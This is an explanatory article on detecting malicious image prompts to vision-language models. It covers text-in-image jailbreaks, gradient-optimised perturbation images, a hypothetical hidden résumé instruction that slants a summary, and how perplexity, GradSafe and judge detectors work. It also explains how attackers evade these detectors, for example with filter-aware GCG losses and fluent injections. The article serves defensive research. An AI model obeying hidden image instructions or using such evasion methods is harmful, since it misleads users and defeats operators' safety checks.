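# Detecting malicious image prompts for vision-language models: perplexity, gradient scores, language-model judges and their limits

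## How images attack a vision-language model, and where a detector can look

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes a picture and text as input and answers in text. It can describe a photograph, read a chart or summarise a scanned document. The models behind commercial assistants such as Claude, GPT and Gemini are VLMs, as are open models such as LLaVA, whose weights anyone can download. Because these models accept pictures, an attacker can use an image as well as text to manipulate them. A malicious image prompt is an image that, with or without accompanying text, can push the model into output that its developer or user does not want.

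Detectors are programs that examine a request or its answer and flag it if it seems malicious. Many were first built for text-only language models. They measure how improbable a text is under the model, what gradients a prompt produces or how much the answers vary, or they ask a model whether a request is harmful. How well these methods work on images depends first on how an image enters the model.

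### From pixels to an answer

The common design has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors. A connector, often a small neural network, converts those vectors into the form that the language model works with. The language model then produces the answer. Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *DE-FIVE*, write the chain as a nested function, which in simplified notation is

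answer = L(C(E(image), text))

with E for the encoder, C for the connector and L for the language model.

Typed text takes another route to the same place. The system splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks each one up in a fixed table that holds one vector per token. The language model thus receives a single sequence of vectors, some from the picture and some from the words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *VLMGuard*, accordingly define a prompt as a pair of visual tokens and text tokens, and the probability of a whole answer as a product over its tokens:

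P(answer | image, text) = P(token 1 | image, text) × P(token 2 | image, text, token 1) × …

The picture is never converted into words on this route, so there is no caption for a filter to inspect. The vectors that leave the connector need not match any entry in the token table. An attacker can change the pixels almost continuously instead of having to choose tokens from that table. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025) estimate that twenty freely chosen text tokens allow up to about 10 to the power of 100 different strings, while a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels allows about 10 to the power of two million different images.

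### Who gets hurt, and what the answer looks like

The simplest malicious image has harmful words written in it. VLMs can read text in pictures, so a request that the model would refuse if someone typed it may get through in an image, even though the typed text beside it looks harmless. Here the user is the attacker, and the people at risk are third parties whom the model's answer could be used to harm. When the attack works, anyone who reads the answer can see that it is harmful.

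A perturbed jailbreak image has the same purpose and the same kind of attacker, but it doesn't need to contain legible words. The attacker uses a model's gradients to find pixel changes that make harmful answers more probable. The changes can be too faint for a person to notice, and one such image can make a model answer many different requests it would otherwise refuse. The output is again openly harmful.

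Indirect prompt injection targets the user. A third party hides an instruction in an image, and the user unknowingly gives that image to the model. Zhong and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a job candidate hides an instruction in a résumé and uploads it to an application database. A personnel manager later asks a VLM for a neutral summary and gets a strong recommendation to interview the candidate. The manager typed nothing suspicious, and the answer is still a summary of the right résumé. Hidden instructions that change an answer's style or slant while keeping it on topic are called meta-instructions, and they are a form of indirect prompt injection.

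Written words and perturbations can each carry either an injection or a jailbreak. For a detector, it is more useful to distinguish attacks by whether the damage shows in the answer. A quiet attack succeeds while the response still reads as a normal reply to the user's question.

Perturbed jailbreak images rarely work on a model other than the one the attacker computed them for. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on more than 40 open VLMs. They jailbroke every model they attacked directly, within about 500 optimisation steps in the single-model attacks, whether or not its language model had gone through safety training. The same images did little or nothing to other models, even those that shared an image encoder or a language model with the target, and attacking eight models at once did not make the images transfer better. The images transferred only between models the team call "highly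 similar". For example, when two VLMs had identical starting weights and overlapping training data, the rate of answers that were both harmful and useful rose on the second model from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with roughly 87.5% on the model attacked directly.

Changing how the connector was trained stopped transfer altogether, which Schaeffer and colleagues take as a strong hint that transfer depends on the hand-over from encoder to language model. They state that they do not claim transferable attacks are impossible, and partial transfer has since been found. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 32% on three small commercial models, compared with 20% with no attack.

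Images computed with gradients transfer poorly between models, so the operator of an open-weight model is the most exposed, because the attacker can compute the image on an exact copy. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a robust defence should include detecting whether an image is jailbreaking the model. Words written in a picture need no gradients, only a model that can read, so poor transfer gives no protection against them.

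### Following one request through the system

When the personnel manager from the earlier example submits the résumé image with a typed request for a neutral summary, a detector can take readings at several points from input to answer.

A detector can first check the typed text, either by using a language model to compute how improbable it is or by having a language-model judge classify it. Both checks take little compute, but neither finds anything suspicious here because the manager's sentence is ordinary.

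A detector can next look at the image itself, before the encoder processes it. Some detectors look for statistical traces that a perturbation leaves in the pixels. The detector that Zhong and colleagues propose does this in part. Others, such as CIDER, remove noise from the image and measure how far its vector representation moves. An image of a résumé with legible instructions in it might not show any such trace.

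As the model processes the image and text, each layer produces activations, the intermediate vectors that the next layer takes as input. Any influence the image has on the start of the answer passes through these activations, so evidence of an attack should be somewhere in them. The detectors VLMGuard and HiddenDetect look for it there. Both need access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a commercial model over the internet does not have.

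A detector can also use an answer that the model never gave. Before the user receives anything, it adds a fixed opening such as "Sure" after the request and computes how the model's weights would have to change to make that opening more likely.

The last place a detector can look is the model's answer. A judge or a guard model, which is a separate model trained to sort requests or responses into safe and unsafe, can check the answer before the user sees it. Another option is to compare several answers, which requires running the model several times. Checking the answer is useful against jailbreaks because the harmful text appears there however the request was made. It is poorly suited to the résumé attack, since a judge that checks for dangerous content would find a polite paragraph recommending a candidate, with no sign that the recommendation came from the candidate.

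A prompt-side detector scores the request before the model answers, and a response-side detector scores the answer. Fang and colleagues define their task as prompt-side detection, so the decision must come before generation starts. Deciding this early is useful when the model can also use tools, because a harmful action may be complete by the time anyone reads the answer.

### What the methods read

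The literature does not always distinguish detectors that examine a model's input from those that examine its output. In their survey of earlier work, Zhong and colleagues write that existing detectors "commonly rely on analyzing the textual outputs of the language model", and they give perplexity, gradient scores and LM judges as examples. An LM judge is a language model or VLM prompted to say whether a request or a response is harmful. The description does not fit the original perplexity and gradient-score methods, and it fits judges only when they assess responses.

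Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, which Zhong and colleagues cite for the method, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) computed it on the prompt alone, without the model's answer. They used GPT-2, a small older model separate from the one under attack. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) likewise describes perplexity filters as "established input-level defenses". *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead applies a perplexity filter to a model's responses, in windows of ten tokens, with a threshold set to flag at most 5% of the responses from a model that nobody has attacked.

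The gradient score comes from *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024). The method pairs the prompt with the word "Sure" and examines the resulting gradients, so the only response involved is one the detector's designers wrote. Xie and colleagues contrast it with detectors that analyse the text of a prompt or a response.

A language-model judge can assess either the user's prompt or the model's response. In the same study, Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the prompt and asked it to reply with just "safe" or "unsafe". They also tested Llama Guard, which was fine-tuned on roughly 10,000 prompts and responses and can classify both.

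| Method | What it reads | When it can run |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, as first proposed | The text of the prompt | Before the answer |
| GradSafe | Gradients from the prompt paired with "Sure" | Before the answer |
| Gradient Cuff, JailGuard | Several answers, to the request or to altered copies of it | After trial answers |
| LM judge, guard model | The request, the answer or both | Before or after |
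| CIDER | The image and a denoised copy | Before the answer |
| HiddenDetect, VLMGuard | Activations inside the model | Before the answer |

A perplexity filter that scores only the typed words cannot detect an attack carried by the image, even if the attack makes the model's answer strange. It gives the same question the same score whether the accompanying image is clean or malicious. If a VLM benchmark shows perplexity separating the two, the score must have included the image or the answer in some way, and the result applies to that adaptation, not to the 2023 filter.

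### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Nearly every detector in the table produces a score that should be higher for attacks than for harmless requests. An operator picks a threshold and flags every request that scores above it. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks flagged, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless requests flagged.

Suppose a detector gives four attacks the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless requests the scores 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.5, it flags three of the four attacks and one of the five harmless requests, so the TPR is 75% and the FPR is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowers the FPR to zero but also lowers the TPR to 50%. At 0.25, the detector flags all four attacks and two of the five harmless requests.

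Each threshold gives a different pair of rates, so researchers often report a figure that does not depend on the threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the area under the curve of TPR plotted against FPR for all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless request, with ties counting half. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of an attack and a harmless request, and the attack scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 85%. A detector that guesses at random gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%.

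AUROC is convenient for comparing methods, but it doesn't account for how rare attacks are, which matters to an operator. Fewer than 1% of the prompts that Alon and Kamfonas collected were attacks. If 100 of 10,000 requests are attacks, the detector above, with its threshold at 0.5, catches 75 of them and raises 1,980 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 27 is genuine. Even if the FPR were 1% at the same TPR, the 99 false alarms would outnumber the attacks caught. Two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at such low FPRs, the only range in which a busy service could run them.

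The rates also depend on what counts as an attack. Alon and Kamfonas label a prompt by its intention, not by whether it gets past a particular model, because malicious users are worth finding even when they fail. Fang and colleagues do the same. Most jailbreak images have no effect on models other than the one they were made for, but under this rule they are still attacks that a detector should flag. A response-side detector that receives only a harmless answer will not flag the image, which counts as a miss even though no harm was done. In indirect injection, the user who submits the image has no bad intention, so the label has to follow the intention of whoever planted the instruction.

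## Perplexity: flagging text that surprises the model

Perplexity combines the probabilities that a language model gives to the tokens of a text into one number, which is low when the text was easy to predict. For a text of t tokens, Alon and Kamfonas use the standard formula:

perplexity = exp( −(1/t) × [log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + … + log P(token t | all earlier tokens)] )

A token's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. A token with a probability of 1 has a loss of zero, and the loss grows as the probability falls. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss.

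If four tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their losses in natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39. The average loss is 1.04, so the perplexity is exp(1.04), or about 2.83. The model was roughly as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens each time. If every token had a probability of one in a thousand, the perplexity would be 1,000.

A prompt's perplexity score depends on which language model computes it. According to the survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), attackers usually compute perplexity with the model they are attacking, while defenders more often use one fixed model for all prompts so that the scores are comparable.

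### Nonsense suffixes

Perplexity detection began as a response to GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a text attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. GCG is an optimiser that searches for a string of tokens that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of the request. The search doesn't reward readable language, so the strings look like scrambled pieces of words, code and punctuation.

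Alon and Kamfonas generated 1,407 prompts with GCG from 67 harmful requests and added 79 human-written jailbreaks. For comparison, they collected about 175,000 ordinary prompts, including questions, instructions, chat messages and code searches. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a GPT-2 perplexity above 1,000. All of them scored above 200, excluding those that still contained the optimiser's starting string of exclamation marks.

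A threshold on perplexity alone still made too many mistakes, because some ordinary prompts scored about ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these prompts were very short, while an attack prompt contains a complete request followed by a long suffix. Alon and Kamfonas therefore added token count as a second feature and trained LightGBM, a classifier built from many small decision trees, on both.

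They measured success with the F2 score. It combines recall, which is another name for the TPR, with precision, the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks, and it gives recall more weight:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

On the test set, a perplexity threshold of 1,000 reached an F2 of 87.2% and the two-feature classifier reached 94.2%. The classifier caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks and none of the 23 handwritten ones. The gain from the length feature may not hold for other attacks, since it relies on GCG prompts being longer than harmless prompts with high GPT-2 perplexity.

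*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested a perplexity filter against GCG on five open models, computing perplexity with the protected model instead of GPT-2. The threshold was the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a set of harmful requests with no suffix attached. On every model, the filter stopped at least 99% of the prompts with a GCG suffix. Harmful requests in ordinary wording are easy to predict, so they have low perplexity, and the threshold guaranteed that every AdvBench request without a suffix would pass.

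Jain and colleagues then tried an attacker who knows about the filter. This attacker makes the optimiser minimise a weighted sum of two losses:

total loss = (1 − α) × jailbreak loss + α × perplexity loss

With α at 0.1, almost all attacks got past the filter. Above that value, the attack succeeded less often than the plain harmful request. The optimiser must pick from a fixed list of tokens, and it could not find strings that were both fluent and effective. Jain and colleagues expect the opposite with images, where an attacker adjusts many continuous values and can usually satisfy a combined objective quickly.

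In more recent work, perplexity still separates garbled text from real requests almost perfectly. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) studies a different use of such text, in which a model's owner plants secret prompts that only that model answers in a particular way, to prove ownership. Perplexity scores from Llama-3.2-1B, a small 2024 model, separated 128 of these prompts, made with a GCG-based method, from real user queries with almost no errors.

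The same study gives a theoretical reason. Suppose a text of n tokens comes either from a random process that picks each token with equal probability from a vocabulary of size V, or from the language model itself. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is

log [ (1/V)^n / P(text) ] = n × (log perplexity − log V)

For texts of equal length, this ratio rises whenever perplexity rises, so a threshold on perplexity is equivalent to a threshold on the ratio. A threshold on the likelihood ratio gives the highest possible TPR for any chosen FPR. Perplexity is therefore the best available test for random tokens, though not necessarily for attacks written as sentences.

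### Looking through a window

Averaging over a whole prompt can hide a short strange passage. Suppose a prompt has 90 ordinary tokens with a loss of 2 each and 10 strange tokens with a loss of 8 each. The average loss is (90 × 2 + 10 × 8) / 100 = 2.6, so the perplexity is about 13.5, compared with about 7.4 without the strange tokens. Many harmless prompts differ in perplexity by more than that. In a document of 1,000 tokens, the same 10 strange tokens would raise the perplexity only from about 7.4 to about 7.8.

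A windowed filter splits the text into short chunks, computes the perplexity of each and flags the prompt if any chunk exceeds the threshold. A chunk that contains exactly the ten strange tokens has an average loss of 8 and a perplexity of about 2,981. If a boundary splits the strange tokens so that a chunk holds five of them and five ordinary ones, its average loss is 5 and its perplexity about 148, still far above that of the surrounding text.

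Jain and colleagues used windows of ten tokens. Their filter-aware attacker, who almost always beat the whole-prompt filter, got past the windowed one only 20% of the time. The window's size relative to the suffix's length matters. When the attacker shortened the suffix from 20 tokens to 10, the share that passed the windowed filter rose from 17% to 32%, and the attack also worked better.

The later paper *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* proposes a detector that flags individual tokens. It takes neighbouring tokens into account because the strange tokens of an adversarial suffix sit next to each other. The flagged tokens can show an operator which part of a prompt caused the alarm.

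*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* computes perplexity with a bigram model instead of a neural network. The paper argues that perplexities from different language models are not comparable and that it is hard to explain why a neural network gave a text a high score. A bigram model estimates the probability of a token from how often it followed the preceding token in a large body of text. The filter applies this model to windows of eight tokens. A high score then comes from particular pairs of tokens that rarely occur together, which a person can look up.

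### Harmless text that looks strange

Perplexity rises for any text that is rare in the scoring model's training data, including much that ordinary users type. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that, with GPT-2, "This film is good" has a perplexity of about 137 and "This film is bad" about 237. Misspelling "good" as "goodd" raises the first sentence's perplexity to about 1,045, which is above the threshold of 1,000 that Alon and Kamfonas found close to optimal for catching attacks.

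Alon and Kamfonas saw high scores for words in other languages, mathematical expressions, program code, misspelled English and unusual symbols, especially in short messages. Text in a language that is rare in the scoring model's training text also scores high, so a filter with a single threshold would flag harmless messages from speakers of that language more often. Some one-word messages, such as "ok" and "thanks", produced no valid score, because the first token has no earlier token to predict it from and a one-token message has no other tokens to average.

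Jain and colleagues measured how often the filters flagged normal instructions from the AlpacaEval collection. Averaged over the five models, the whole-prompt filter flagged about 6% of them and the windowed filter about 9%. The windowed rate ranged from about 2.5% on ChatGLM to 16% on Guanaco. The researchers call losing one harmless request in ten untenable, and suggest applying further checks to high-perplexity prompts instead of refusing them outright.

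Perplexity filters miss attacks written in fluent language. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) confirmed this when a perplexity threshold worked extremely well against injected emails full of unreadable tokens but poorly against readable ones.

### What perplexity can mean when there is an image

The perplexity formula requires a probability for each token that occurred. The language model supplies these for typed text, but an image's positions have no "correct" token, so there is no loss to compute there. The image can only serve as context for the text.

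Conditional perplexity handles this case. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) uses it to find intrusions in computer logs, where earlier log entries serve as context and only the current entry receives a score. With an image as the context and a typed question as the text to score, the formula becomes

perplexity(question | image) = exp( −(1/t) × sum of log P(question token | image, earlier question tokens) )

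This works only if the image comes before the question in the input. This kind of language model predicts each token from what precedes it, so a later image can't change the question's score. The image comes first in the formats Fang and colleagues use for LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL.

*Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) computes a similar measure for the image positions themselves. It takes the vectors that the final layer of a VLM produces at those positions, converts each into probabilities over the vocabulary, and measures how spread out the probabilities are. The average spread, which the paper calls visual entropy, indicates how definite the model's interpretation of a picture is. It isn't a perplexity, since there is no actual token to compare with the prediction, and the paper uses it to study ambiguous pictures, not attacks.

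If a test uses the same questions with clean and with malicious images, a score that leaves the image out is identical in both groups. With two questions that score 10 and 30, there are four ways to pair an attack with a harmless prompt:

| Score of the attack | Score of the harmless prompt | Contribution to AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | ½ (tie) |
| 10 | 30 | 0 |
| 30 | 10 | 1 |
| 30 | 30 | ½ (tie) |

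The contributions add up to 2 out of 4, so the AUROC is 50%. It is 50% for any number of questions, because each pair in which the attack scores higher has a matching pair in which the harmless prompt does, and ties count half. Changing the language model or window size makes no difference, because the two groups differ only in their images.

A text-only score can do better than 50% when the questions differ between the groups, but then it may be detecting the difference in wording. In one of the benchmark mixtures that Fang and colleagues use, the attacks come from JailBreakV-28K, where 20,000 of the 28,000 attacks are text-based, and the harmless prompts come from a separate collection of image captions. A detector could score well on this mixture without using the images.

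Including the image removes the mathematical obstacle, but an attack won't necessarily raise the score. Conditional perplexity measures how predictable a question is after a given picture. An odd question about a harmless photograph might therefore score high, while a malicious image might barely change the probability of "Describe this picture". An attacker with access to the model could also choose pixel changes that keep the question's perplexity low. Jain and colleagues' remark about continuous inputs suggests that this would be easier than it was for text suffixes.

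When the attack consists of legible words in the image, an operator could extract them with text-recognition software and compute their perplexity. This would help detect gibberish, but a hidden instruction in a résumé, such as a sentence asking for a favourable summary, would pass because it is ordinary prose.

### A perplexity of one token

The perplexity baseline in Fang and colleagues' VLM tests differs from all of the filters above. They adapt published code for the standard formula but "calculate the score of the last input token". For a single token the formula reduces to

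perplexity = exp( −log P(last token) ) = 1 / P(last token)

In the example with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the whole text has a perplexity of 2.83, while the last token alone has a perplexity of 4. The difference matters more when a strange passage is in the middle of the text. The next table uses the 100-token prompt again and assumes that its final token is ordinary, with a loss of 2.

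| Prompt | Whole-prompt perplexity | Highest window of ten | Last token only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary tokens | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| The same, with ten strange tokens in the middle | 13.5 | 2,981 | 7.4 |

The last-token score would miss the strange passage unless the passage changed how predictable the final token is. But the final token comes after both the image and the question, so its probability can depend on the image. The proof that a text-only score must reach exactly 50% therefore doesn't apply to the last-token score.

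Fang and colleagues do not specify which token they count as the last. In the LLaVA format, a fixed label announcing the assistant's turn follows the user's question. If they score the last token of that label, they measure how predictable the formatting is, which would hardly vary between prompts. If they score the last token of the question, they may measure little more than whether the user typed a question mark. Their perplexity results, which are close to chance on two of three benchmark mixtures, therefore show only how a one-token score performs on a VLM. Alon and Kamfonas's whole-prompt score, Jain and colleagues' windows or a full conditional perplexity may perform differently.

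### Scoring the answer instead

The same formula can also measure the perplexity of the answer's tokens, given the image and question as context. A low value means the model gave high probability to the words it wrote.

Token entropy is a close relative. It uses the probabilities of all the tokens that the model could have written at a position, whereas perplexity uses only the one that it did write. *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) computes it for VLM answers as

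entropy = − sum over all tokens v of P(v) × log P(v)

and averages the result over the answer. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the entropy is 1.04. It would be zero if the model were certain of the next token. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) lists both measures as ways to estimate how uncertain a model is about its output.

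To detect attacks, this variant would have to assume that a manipulated model writes words to which it assigns low probability. There is good reason to doubt this, because a model produces its answer by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability given the image and the question. If it always picks the most probable token, the loss of that token can't exceed the entropy at that position, because entropy is the average loss over all the options and the most probable token has the smallest loss. An answer therefore tends to have low perplexity under the model that wrote it.

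Perturbed jailbreak images make the problem worse. They are optimised to raise the probability that the attacked model assigns to a harmful answer, which is the same as lowering the answer's perplexity under that model.

A weak attack might be detectable from the model's uncertainty about how to begin its answer. If the model is evenly split between an opening that refuses and one that complies, the entropy over those two options is 0.69 nats. If a stronger attack raises the probability of complying to 99%, the entropy falls to 0.06 nats. A detector that looks for uncertainty would then miss the stronger attack, even though it catches the weaker one.

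An operator could instead score the answer with the image removed, or with a separate language model. This might expose words that only the malicious image made likely. But good answers about harmless pictures also contain details that can't be predicted without the picture, such as the colour of a dog's collar or a number on a chart. And a fluent recommendation of a job candidate would get an unremarkable perplexity score from any language model, whether or not the candidate's hidden instruction caused it.

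Recent work on VLMs uses these scores mainly to find the models' mistakes. *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* uses token entropy to find hallucinations, which are statements that the image doesn't support. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) reports that a new method does better than both log-perplexity and token entropy on visual question answering. Neither experiment involves an attacker, so neither provides a detection rate for malicious images.

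A model's confidence can be misleading even when it makes ordinary mistakes. *Inv-Entropy* (2025) notes that token probabilities greatly understate uncertainty because a model can be "confidently wrong", and that providers of closed models often don't reveal these probabilities. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) report that attackers can perturb an image to change a model's prediction while its confidence still looks plausible. They studied CLIP-style models, which match images with texts and don't write answers, so the finding supports the argument about generated text only indirectly.

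One experiment did use output probabilities to detect image jailbreaks, with better results. In *The First to Know*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a simple linear classifier on the scores a VLM gives to every possible first token of its answer. The attacks combined a generated picture with written words. To keep the test from being too easy, the team made 1,800 harmless image-question pairs in the same style. The classifier's AUROC was about 95% to 98% on LLaVA and InstructBLIP.

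This method differs from entropy and perplexity. Entropy measures only how widely the probability is spread, while the classifier learns from labelled examples which tokens gain or lose probability in an attack. Zhao and colleagues also found that the scores for later tokens were less informative. Averaging over a 200-token answer gives the first token a weight of only 0.5%, so perplexity or entropy computed over the whole answer would mostly measure positions where the signal is weaker.

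Zhao and colleagues found that CLIP alone, which has no language model to write answers, also identified the jailbreaks effectively. They take this as evidence that the datasets are biased, with attack images that differ noticeably from normal ones. Some of their classifier's success may therefore come from recognising the pictures themselves.

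## GradSafe: comparing the gradients of a forced "Sure"

GradSafe is the prompt-side detector that attaches the reply "Sure" to a request and examines the gradients. A request scores high if making that reply more likely would take the same changes to the model's weights as it does for requests already known to be harmful. The loss is easy to define even when the prompt contains an image, because the model only has to predict a word:

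loss = −log P("Sure" | prompt)

The gradient of this loss contains one number for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Xie and colleagues used Llama-2 7B, a text-only chat model from 2023 with about seven billion weights, so each prompt produced that many numbers. Many of these have little to do with safety, so the method first searches for the relevant ones.

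### Finding the useful slices

The weights of a language model form matrices, and so do their gradients. Xie and colleagues cut each gradient matrix into rows and, separately, into columns. For Llama-2 7B this gives 1,359,872 rows and 1,138,688 columns, or 2,498,560 slices in all. Each slice is a list of numbers and therefore has a direction, which GradSafe compares between prompts using cosine similarity:

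cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

The result is 1 if two slices point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The slices' lengths don't affect it.

Four text prompts serve as references. The safe ones ask for a cake recipe and a story about pets. The unsafe ones ask for fake news and for pornography, the latter inside a handwritten jailbreak. For every slice, GradSafe averages the two unsafe gradients and measures how similar each of the four references is to that average. It then computes

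gap = mean similarity of the unsafe references − mean similarity of the safe references

and keeps the slices with a gap above 1. Xie and colleagues call the corresponding weights "safety-critical parameters". In Llama-2 7B, 11.78% of the rows and 3.53% of the columns passed, about 200,000 slices. Because a cosine can't exceed 1, a gap above 1 is possible only if the safe references have a negative mean similarity. On these slices, the safe prompts pull the weights away from the average direction of the unsafe prompts.

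The next table works through three slices of two numbers each. Real slices contain thousands.

| | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reference A | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | (4, 3) |
| Unsafe reference B | (4, 0) | (3, 0) | (4, −3) |
| Average unsafe gradient | (3, 0) | (2, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Safe reference A | (−3, 4) | (4, 3) | (−4, 3) |
| Safe reference B | (0, 5) | (3, 4) | (0, 5) |
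| Mean similarity, unsafe | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Mean similarity, safe | −0.3 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| Gap | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Kept | Yes | No | Yes |

Slice 2 fails because its gradients for the safe reference prompts point in much the same direction as those for the unsafe ones. Changing the weights in that slice might make the model more likely to begin any answer with "Sure". GradSafe stores the average unsafe gradients of slices 1 and 3 and discards the rest.

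To score a new prompt, the detector pairs it with "Sure", computes the gradient and averages the cosine similarities over the stored slices. If the new gradient is (3, 4) in slice 1 and (4, 3) in slice 3, the similarities are 0.6 and 0.8, so the score is 0.7. A prompt with (−3, 4) and (3, 4) in the same slices has similarities of −0.6 and 0.6, so its score is zero. Xie and colleagues flagged prompts that scored above 0.25, so the detector would flag only the first prompt.

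GradSafe attributes this pattern to safety training, which teaches a chat model to refuse harmful requests. To make the model answer such a request with "Sure", the weights would have to change in a way that undoes part of this training, whatever the request is about. The gradients for harmful requests should therefore point in a similar direction for some weights, while harmless requests have no refusal to undo. This pattern has been observed, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee that the gradients of two harmful requests will agree on any slice, or that those of a new attack will agree with the references.

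### The 2024 results on text

Xie and colleagues tested GradSafe on two sets of text prompts. ToxicChat contains 10,166 prompts from real conversations, half of them reserved for testing. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. The safe prompts, such as questions that use "kill" innocently, are designed to reveal overcautious models.

Their main measure was AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. The curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and a perfect detector has an area of 1. A detector that guesses at random has an area roughly equal to the share of unsafe prompts in the test set, which is 0.444 for XSTest. AUPRC values from test sets with different shares of attacks are therefore not directly comparable. Xie and colleagues also reported the F1 score at a single threshold, which weights precision and recall equally:

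F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Detector | AUPRC, ToxicChat | AUPRC, XSTest | F1, ToxicChat | F1, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe with Llama-2 | 0.755 | 0.936 | 0.707 | 0.900 |
| Llama Guard | 0.635 | 0.889 | 0.517 | 0.819 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.604 | 0.779 | 0.246 | 0.577 |
| GPT-4 as judge | No score | No score | 0.604 | 0.921 |
| Llama-2 as judge | No score | No score | 0.373 | 0.672 |

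GradSafe beat Llama Guard on both sets, even though Llama Guard is a Llama-2 7B model with extra training for this task. GPT-4 did slightly better than GradSafe on XSTest. Based on precision and recall, GPT-4 caught 194 of the 200 unsafe prompts and raised about 27 false alarms, while GradSafe caught 190 and raised about 32. Llama-2's gradients separated safe from unsafe prompts far better than its answers did. When Xie and colleagues asked the model for a verdict, it called about three-quarters of the safe XSTest prompts unsafe.

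On ToxicChat, which is closer to real traffic, GradSafe missed a third of the unsafe prompts, and a quarter of its alarms were false. Most of its advantage over Llama Guard there came from selecting slices of the gradient. When Xie and colleagues compared entire gradients instead, the AUPRC fell from 0.755 to 0.633, about the same as Llama Guard's.

These results predate the current generation of models and are mainly about harmful requests, though Xie and colleagues use "unsafe" and "jailbreak" interchangeably. ToxicChat includes some jailbreaks, but the XSTest prompts are short, plain sentences, so a good score on them is weak evidence that the detector can recognise an image optimised to make a model comply.

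### What the forced reply contributes

If GradSafe relies on safety training, it should fail on a model that never had any. Xie and colleagues tested it on a version of Llama-2 that had only been pretrained. GradSafe's AUPRC on XSTest was 0.574 with that model, compared with 0.936 with the chat version and 0.444 for guessing. This supports their explanation, although chat training changes more than a model's willingness to refuse.

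They also changed the forced reply. "I'm sorry" worked almost as well as "Sure", with an AUPRC of 0.914, while "I" reached only 0.687. The weak result for "I" makes sense, because the word can begin either a refusal or an offer of help. That a refusal works so well is more surprising, but a simplified case shows why it might. Suppose the model can give only two replies, "Sure" with probability p and a refusal with probability 1 − p. Let g be the gradient of the difference between the raw scores that the model assigns to them. Then

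gradient of the loss for "Sure" = −(1 − p) × g

gradient of the loss for the refusal = p × g

Changing the forced reply reverses the direction of the gradient for every prompt, including the references, so the cosine similarity between any two prompts' gradients stays the same.

In this simplified case, p affects only the length of the gradient, which cosine similarity ignores. GradSafe's score therefore depends on which weights would have to change, not on how likely the model is to say "Sure". Zhao and colleagues' first-token classifier directly uses the model's scores for possible first tokens. A real model chooses among thousands of tokens, so the separation is less clean, but the two methods still use different information.

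### Training a classifier on the similarities

GradSafe gives every stored slice the same weight in its average. A variant called GradSafe-Adapt learns the weights from labelled prompts instead. It uses the cosine similarities as inputs to a logistic regression, a classifier that computes

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …)))

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the similarities and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A slice that separates safe from unsafe prompts well gets a large weight, and an uninformative one gets a weight near zero. The language model itself doesn't change.

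Training GradSafe-Adapt on ToxicChat raised the AUPRC on that dataset's test half from 0.755 to 0.816. At the thresholds Xie and colleagues used, recall rose from 67% to 87%, while precision fell from 75% to 62%. With only a fifth of the training data, or about 1,000 prompts, GradSafe-Adapt did about as well as Llama Guard fine-tuned on the full set. Because the training and test prompts came from the same collection, these results show that the variant can adapt to a known kind of traffic with little data.

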